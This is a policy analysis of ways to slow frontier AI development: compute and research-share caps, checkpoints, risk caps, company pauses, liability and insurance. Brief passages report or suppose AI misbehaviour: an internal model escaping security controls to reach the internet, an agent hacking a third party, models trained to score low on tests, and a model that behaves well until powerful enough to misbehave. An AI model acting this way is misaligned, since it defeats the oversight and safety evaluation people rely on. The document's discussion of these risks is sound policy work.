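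A federal speed limit would probably face a veto. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Wiblin (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*) thinks an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding President Trump would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a speed limit, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports, which would make a later speed limit easier to enforce but would not slow AI companies by themselves.

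### What a law could limit

A speed limit needs something that inspectors can measure.

| Limit on | What inspectors measure | How they could check it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per training run | Arithmetic operations | Chip counts, running times, cloud suppliers' records | Split one run into several |
| Share of computing power for capability research | Percentage spent on each use | Audits of computing logs | Label capability research as safety work |
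| Use of AI to improve AI | Days before a new model may help build the next | Logs of what staff and agents use the model for | Use a smaller copy of the new model |
| Interval between models | Dates | Public releases, power use at training sites | Call a new model an update |
| Progress past a capability checkpoint | Test scores and evidence of safety | Repeat tests by an outside evaluator | Train the model to score low |

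Of the quantities a law could limit, the computation used in each training run is the easiest to count. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran can estimate the total. But researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same computation, so a fixed limit restrains companies less each year.

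A cap on the share of computing power used for capability research leaves companies free to choose the size of each training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor to verify the reports. Their example company uses 64% for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for filters against misuse and 4% for other research, including safety. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

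Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a somewhat shorter delay of almost nine months. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% would lengthen the race from 16.6 months to 25.4. The chance of catastrophe would still be between 52% and 66%, his figures for common limits of 10% and 25%. Larsen and Dean also think their cap would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra year to build a more lasting regime.

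The cap would ease capital pressure, because the company could use the freed chips to serve paying customers. Anthropic, for example, has had more demand than it could serve. The auditor would have to settle many disputes over how to classify experiments, since one that makes a model follow instructions better is both safety work and a product improvement.

Limits on using AI to improve AI address the feedback loop that worries Amodei most. Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, with an exception for safety work.

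Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the level he fears, so waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because the company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

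A minimum interval between releases is the easiest limit for outsiders to observe. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more frontier models on 9 November, 48 days later, so a six-month minimum would have blocked them. But a company could keep training during the interval and then release a larger improvement, which would give users and regulators less warning.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds, with new safety evidence due at each one. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the right next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number is better. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can still monitor what its model does.

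OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of an article on the proposals. A regulator could fix that by making every company test its models on the same secret text. A harder problem is that further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. Amodei also prefers checkpoints to limits on computing power, but he gives no values for them and would leave those to an agency such as CAISI, the government's AI testing unit.

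### A cap on assessed risk

A law could also cap the risk from each company's work and let the company decide how to stay under the cap. In August the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, included this among several tentative ideas for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they had spent only most of a week on the ideas. As Gan describes it, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set the cap. In the project's example of three companies, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

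That is a large reduction, equal to removing 63% of the cumulative hazard in Gan's terms, but no aviation regulator would accept the remaining danger. If the three companies carried equal and independent risks, each could still have a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 40% figure is the project's untested judgment of what such a regime could achieve.

A risk cap rewards safety research by letting companies that make their work safer go faster. But it depends on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article on the project's own blog, argues that assessors cannot say, even in theory, what would prove a dangerous model safe. Because the pressure to continue is strong, he expects them to approve models on weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before with official approval.

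Westover also objects that rules that only block dangerous releases may act too late and do not stop thieves from stealing a company's research. That objection does not apply to Amodei's version, which would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. But both versions lack a reliable way to assess risk, which is the best reason to begin with a limit on something countable, such as the share of computing power, while assessors learn.

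The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, would combine the two approaches. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes first defining when automated AI research becomes severely risky, and only then having the government give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so most of their recommendations prepare for a limit without imposing one.

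### Binding one company or all three

The companies could adopt any of these limits without a law. Gan calculates the effect when one of the three companies in his model keeps to a limit and the other two choose their best response. Without a limit, all three spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The last column shows the limited company's chance of winning the lead prize, calculated with Gan's formula for the contest. Without a limit, that chance is 33%.

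| Limit on research share | Rivals' research share if the limit binds one company | Catastrophe if it binds one | Catastrophe if it binds all three | Limited company's chance of the prize if it is alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

When only one of the three companies follows a speed limit, the reduction in the chance of catastrophe is 27% to 30% of the reduction when the same limit binds all three. Most of the smaller reduction comes from the danger that company no longer adds. At the strictest limit, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61% if its rivals did not react, and their partial slowdown lowers it only to 57%.

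Amodei (2026) believes that restraint spreads in ways the model leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for publishing risk reports, which takes little effort, but there is no example yet of a company slowing down to win over recruits.

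Amodei argues that Anthropic has more influence in moving other companies toward good practice when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. Amodei now says that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

### What breaking the limit must cost

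A common rule works only if companies don't expect to gain by breaking it. In the two-company example, at a 5% risk of disaster, speeding up adds 26 to a company's expected payoff whatever its rival does, taking it from 50 to 76 or from 19 to 45. If the government collects fines immediately, before any disaster, the expected fine must exceed 26. (The earlier figure of 27.4 was higher because that payment was due only if the company survived.) The fine itself must exceed 52 if inspectors detect half of all breaches, or 28.9 if they detect nine in ten.

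The EU's highest fine for general-purpose AI is 3% of worldwide turnover, or only 2.4 for a company with sales of 80. In this example, the fine is too small to enforce a speed limit even if inspectors caught every breach. Much higher fines might bankrupt a company that had already spent its money on chips, and might not deter a company about to win an enormous prize.

An order to stop using the model that broke the limit would remove the gain from speeding up. Better detection also lowers the penalty a government needs, and evaluators inside the company can help detect breaches. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, so these evaluators matter most when the breach is internal.

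### What companies paused in 2026

Companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, which gives a little evidence about the cost of slowing down.

| Company | What it stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February | About four months |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, a late stage of training | August | About two weeks |
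| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Open-ended when announced |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks |

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns. The company stopped work again in September after an internal model got past security controls and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI was responding to trouble both times, so these cases show that a company will stop when something goes wrong, but not that it will slow down in advance.

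Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that, as a precaution, Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough. The company has also held back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better.

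UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security teams during the delay, with more than 100 others to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. But smaller-scale capability research continues and will make up part of the lost time.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. It still concludes that the company moved something, because the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provides some verification. Embedded evaluators could provide more, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them.

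It is unclear whether rivals gained from these delays. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Both companies have a reason to overstate what they lost by being cautious. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but it probably started building them before its rivals stopped work.

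Anthropic's shares rose 16% on 30 November, the day the latest delay was announced, according to UA.News, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day. In Gan's contest, a six-week delay would cut the chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 31% for one of three evenly matched companies. A delay that short is weak evidence of what companies would do in a year-long slowdown.

On 30 November, leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined Anthropic and OpenAI in calling for binding limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). Anthropic is still the only one of the four known to be delaying its next model as a precaution. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies do not lose ground, but it has not said who should enforce them.

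### Developers abroad and open models

An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers, and Trump has made the race with China his main argument against slowing down. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

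In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index, which combines many tests. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 on the same index for its best model, ahead of the other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) it compared. On these scores the Americans were clearly ahead, but a lead in points does not convert directly into a lead in months.

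If Chinese developers kept their present speed while American companies stopped completely, an American lead of six to 12 months would last six to 12 months. If the Americans halved their speed, it would last 12 to 24 months. A year's delay from Larsen and Dean's cap could therefore use up the whole lead.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a slower American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. The large-scale copying that Anthropic has reported makes this plausible, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on it. Amodei wants to combine speed limits with stricter export controls on chips, and The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he backs three such bills. Better protection of model weights would also help. A limit could relax if foreign models came within an agreed distance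 of American ones, but companies that wanted to go faster would then have a reason to exaggerate how close those models were.

Open-weight models raise a different problem because no government can recall a file that people have already downloaded. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A capability that a legal checkpoint delays at an American company could therefore be free to download within a year.

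A limit would still give banks, hospitals and software makers those months to repair weaknesses, perhaps with help from the model the company was not allowed to sell widely. It would do much less about loss of control, because a dangerous open model would be just as hard to control after the delay unless researchers had learned how in the meantime.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Companies may keep buying chips while a limit is in force and then use them all when it ends. Suppose all three companies in Gan's model stop capability research for the first 12 months of the race and then return to a 50% share. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, which doubles the speed of research, so they finish after 23.2 months instead of 18. The pause delays the finish by only about five months, and the race after it takes 11 months instead of 18. By the same arithmetic, a six-week pause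 at the start delays the finish by about 17 days.

The pause gives the companies five more months of safety research before they finish. But people have less time to react as the most capable models arrive. A limit that falls gradually, or a share cap that rises by a few points every quarter, would avoid a sudden jump.

A company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back, so the problem remains, but a sudden return to research would lose the revenue from those customers. Companies that expected a long limit might also order fewer chips. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down.

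### Who gains from a speed limit

Many critics expect a speed limit to protect the leading companies. Sacks called both Amodei's September plan and his November plan regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then keep others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never discusses controlling the officials who could shut it down.

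Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, let states go further than the federal rules, and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, doubts the charge of regulatory capture for another reason. He thinks companies capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Public scrutiny may protect the first version of a law better than later amendments and guidance, which fewer people follow.

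The form of a limit affects how much it helps the leader. Suppose one company has 100 units of computing power and a rival has 40. If each can use at most 15% of its computing power for capability research, they can use 15 and 6 units, so the leader keeps its 2.5-to-1 advantage. A cap of 6 units for each company removes that advantage, but smaller companies could then join the race, which raises the danger in Gan's model.

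A checkpoint stops the leading company first and lets rivals catch up to the same point. Anthropic, which is ahead on several measures, is asking for one, which counts a little against the charge that it only wants protection from competition. A checkpoint could still protect the largest companies if smaller rivals could not afford to produce the evidence needed to pass. It also gives officials the most discretion, and the June order against Fable 5 showed how they can use that discretion without a published standard.

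## Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets a company decide how fast to go but makes it pay for the harm it does to others, whereas a speed limit requires an official to set the pace. A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to consider victims' losses before it acts, so liability most directly addresses risks to others that developers would otherwise ignore. Sacks thinks liability already restrains the leading companies.

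### Negligence and strict liability

Most American accident cases depend on negligence. The victim must show that the defendant took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. In the two-company example, with a 5% risk and 1,000 of outside damage, care costs a company 26 and prevents an average of 50 of harm to others, so a company that speeds up is negligent under Hand's test.

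Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that the defendant was careless. For example, people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if they took reasonable precautions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* and wants the law to treat frontier AI development the same way.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a good deal in a race. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, courts applying negligence in practice mostly compare a defendant with the best practice in its industry. Suppose the two companies could afford any award. If the rival is careful, a company that speeds up falls below the industry's standard and owes 50 on average. That leaves it an expected 26, so it does better to stay careful. If the rival is fast, speeding up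 is normal practice, so a company that speeds up owes nothing and expects 45, compared with 19 if it stays careful. So under negligence, both may stay careful or both may race. Under strict liability, a fast company owes 50 on average whatever its rival does, so it always does better to be careful.

Courts can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932 Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for sending them to sea without working radios, although most tug companies did not supply them. But a developer that tested its models for as long as its competitors would still have a decent defense.

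Strict liability also affects whether a company builds a dangerous model at all. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm its model still causes, however large. Strict liability makes it pay for that harm too, which is a drawback when nobody could have prevented the accident and the product was useful.

### Damages larger than the company

Speeding up is worth 26 to a company and leads to disaster 5% of the time, so the damages would have to exceed 520 (26 ÷ 0.05) to outweigh the gain. That is more than five times the value of the whole market. If the market were worth as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together, about $2.35 trillion, the damages would have to exceed $12 trillion.

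A company that speeds up alone has only 80 for a court to take. If it loses everything 5% of the time, it expects 76. Liability doesn't change that figure, because the disaster in the example already ruined the company. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Weil wrote in Noema that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care if the harm grew larger.

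Liability works better on smaller harms. Suppose a company would earn $200 million more by cutting a month of tests, and the cut adds a 5% chance of a serious accident. Damages above $4 billion would make the cut unprofitable on average, and Anthropic has more than enough cash to pay them. So Sacks has a point about accidents like the one at Hugging Face. But Amodei fears a swarm that causes hundreds of billions of dollars of harm, which is already close to the limit of what Anthropic could pay. If a developer went bankrupt, its victims would have to split its remaining assets with its chip and data center suppliers.

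An insurance premium avoids this problem because the company pays it while it still has money. The table shows the expected payoff for a company that speeds up alone, if an insurer charges it 5% of the cover and charges careful companies nothing. A company that stays careful expects 50.

| What a fast company must pay | When | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Damages of 1,000 | After the disaster | 76, since it has nothing left |
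| Premium of 5, for cover up to 100 | Before | 71 |
| Premium of 26, for cover up to 520 | Before | 50 |
| Premium of 50, for cover up to 1,000 | Before | 26 |

The premium deters speeding up only if the insurer can tell a fast company from a careful one. If it charged both of them 25, speeding up would still be worth 26 more than staying careful. The cover needed is also far larger than insurers sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most cover any company can buy at less than $20 billion. The capital behind all American property and liability insurance, including home and car insurance, is about $1.1 trillion.

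### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of catastrophe when they cause smaller accidents, which they can survive. If an AI system did harm that a court could compensate, and the same conduct might have caused a harm too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the present system cannot make companies pay for this risk, because most of the expected harm lies in disasters after which compensation would not be feasible. Harvard College (2026) lists the other two parts of his plan, strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

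Suppose half of all fast projects have a warning accident before any disaster. Punitive damages of more than 52 per accident would then cancel the gain of 26, and a company that holds 80 could pay them. If only a quarter of fast projects had a warning accident, the damages would have to exceed 104, which is more than the company has. Even taking everything the company has would deter it, when its rival is careful, only if more than about a third of fast projects had warning accidents.

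The plan would probably need new legislation, and its awards might still exceed constitutional limits. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss would satisfy the Constitution. An award of 52 for a warning accident that did 2 of damage would be 26 times the loss. A jury would also have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that did not happen, which professional assessors cannot yet do reliably.

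A subtler objection is that companies might learn to prevent small warning accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company would save the most by fixing faults that could also cause a catastrophe. This suits agents that break out of a test and hack a third party, because the small accident resembles the large one. It would do little about a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave.

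Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that some scholars would limit or bar punitive damages in a special liability regime for AI catastrophes, while Weil would expand them. An insurer would find it hard to price a punitive award that depended on a jury's view of an unprecedented disaster.

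### How nuclear operators insure one another

The United States has required nuclear plants to carry liability cover since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the law works now.

1. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay no more than $24.7 million a year for each one, so the full amount would take more than six years to collect.
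3. Together these layers provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay more and where to find the money.

The owners accept all liability to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of their legal defenses. Victims therefore do not have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a parts supplier was at fault. The largest payout so far was about $71 million, after Three Mile Island, so the shared layer has never paid anything.

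Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the industry's liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims get a certain and fairly quick source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, says in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* that investors need the certainty. Economists have valued the cap at under $1 million to more than $20 million a year per reactor, depending largely on how likely they think a very large accident is. The cap is a subsidy at any of these values, because someone else bears the cost above it.

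Congress accepted that subsidy because it wanted more reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap helped encourage private investment. AI companies have had no trouble finding investors, and a cap on their liability could undo the deterrent. In the two-company example, any cap on damages below 520 would leave speeding up worthwhile even for a company that could pay.

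The shared layer also spreads the cost of carelessness. The owner of a single reactor that did $15 billion of damage would pay its $158 million share, about 1% of the total, on top of its own insurance and the loss of its plant. If the two companies in the example split the 1,000 of outside damage equally and could afford it, the fast one would expect to pay 25, just less than the 26 it gains. The careful one would also expect to pay 25 for a danger it didn't create, so it would have a strong reason to want inspections.

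In 1975 Congress made nuclear plant owners share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, but they formed no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout says he thinks payments due only after an accident get less attention from operators than premiums paid in advance. Nuclear operators now pay such premiums to their mutual insurer.

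### What AI companies can buy

Insurers began selling policies for chatbot errors in 2025. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower. The reinsurer Munich Re now offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo and so has an interest in describing a shortage, says that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

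Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Aon, a broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is in policies that neither mention nor exclude it. The company that writes the industry's standard forms has issued optional exclusions. One of them removes coverage for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By the middle of 2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions of this type across 49 states but had applied few so far, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Marsh, the largest broker, says it will steer clients away from insurers that impose AI exclusions.

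The new AI insurance policies also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude any system that its owner cannot explain. On a strict reading, that would exclude every frontier model, since no developer can fully explain one.

Insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it, which gives outsiders some evidence that someone with money at stake has examined it. Sacks has suggested that insurers could also strengthen the White House Accord, for example by refusing to cover directors personally after a company's own controls had reported a safety problem. Directors might then insist on fixing the problem, or they might equally prefer that nobody record it.

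Public reports of insurers paying claims under the new policies are hard to find. The break-in at Hugging Face shows what a claim might look like. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that a typical cyber policy could cover the victim, because it responds to unauthorized access regardless of who or what gained it. The developer's own cyber policy may not pay for an attack on a third party. The developer's cover for professional mistakes usually requires someone to allege a wrongful act, which is hard to identify when an agent acted by itself.

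### Lawsuits and bills

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans still have a new law on defective products, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Victims do not have to prove fault, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, so the law would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

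American victims rely mainly on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system acted autonomously. The best-known cases concern chatbots and suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's death and treated the app as a product for most of her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Other families are suing OpenAI.

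The largest known payout came from a copyright dispute, not an accident. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law sets damages for each work, so nobody had to estimate a loss or trace its cause. The sum is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Members of Congress have several proposals.

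- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would extend the federal hacking law to companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly does damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards.
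- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. Third parties matter most here because, unlike customers, they have no contract with the developer and cannot take their business elsewhere. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes the bill as a draft.
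- Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care in September, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not find out what would count as reasonable, and reported that part of the measure would block some state laws.

The Hawley bill and the duty of care both depend on the word "reasonable", so they have the same weakness as negligence if every company hurries. But Hawley's support shows that liability appeals to some Republicans who oppose an antitrust exemption.

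### Whether insurers reduce accidents

Insurance can make people careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that laws requiring drivers to buy insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers but led to more deaths on the road. But when Michigan closed a public fund that paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks, tank owners had to buy private insurance at prices that depended on the risk. Haitao Yin and colleagues found in 2011 that leaks then fell by more than 20%.

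Trout's review of many industries finds a similar split. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made it worse, while cover for spills and leaking tanks seems to have reduced them. Insurers do best when they are owned by their customers or serve a single industry, and have a poorer record in fast-moving markets. Cyber insurers have pushed companies to adopt better log-in checks, but critics say they also supply lawyers who keep damaging findings secret.

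AI has several of the features that make insurers less effective. Insurers have almost no record of AI losses, and a premium based on last year's model may be wrong for this year's. Insurers entering a new market may also underprice their cover to win customers and collect data. An insurer that demands six months of testing can lose a developer to one that asks for six weeks, and insurers then compete by loosening their requirements.

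Courts are slow, too. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the punitive damages until 2008, when it limited them to about a tenth of the jury's original award. Proving causation could also be difficult. If a terrorist used several chatbots and a library to make a pathogen, the victims would have to show that the terrorist could not have made it without one developer's model, and that developer would hold most of the records.

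Trout, who works for an AI insurer and so has a stake in the answer, proposes a rule designed to avoid the worst of these problems. Only the few leading developers would have to buy cover, for named catastrophes and for at least $2 billion each. They could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies that large, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make the insurance industry cover them if they didn't. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut its safety demands, and it could afford research that all its members would use.

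The premium alone would hardly slow anyone. At 10% of the cover, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about one day of Anthropic's revenue. The rule would work mainly through the insurer's power to inspect developers and refuse them cover, since a developer without cover could not legally operate. That would make the insurer a private licensing body, which would need clear standards as much as a public one does. If the developers owned the insurer, they would also vote on one another's costs and release conditions, so it would need protection from antitrust law and a board member from outside the industry.

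Like an approval law, an insurance mandate could bind foreign developers that sell in the United States, but not those that only publish their weights from abroad. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests using catastrophe bonds to cover part of the largest losses. Investors put up the money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens, so victims would have something to collect even if the developer were bankrupt. But the bonds would cover only developers that took part, and would discourage rushing only if investors demanded a higher return from companies that rushed.
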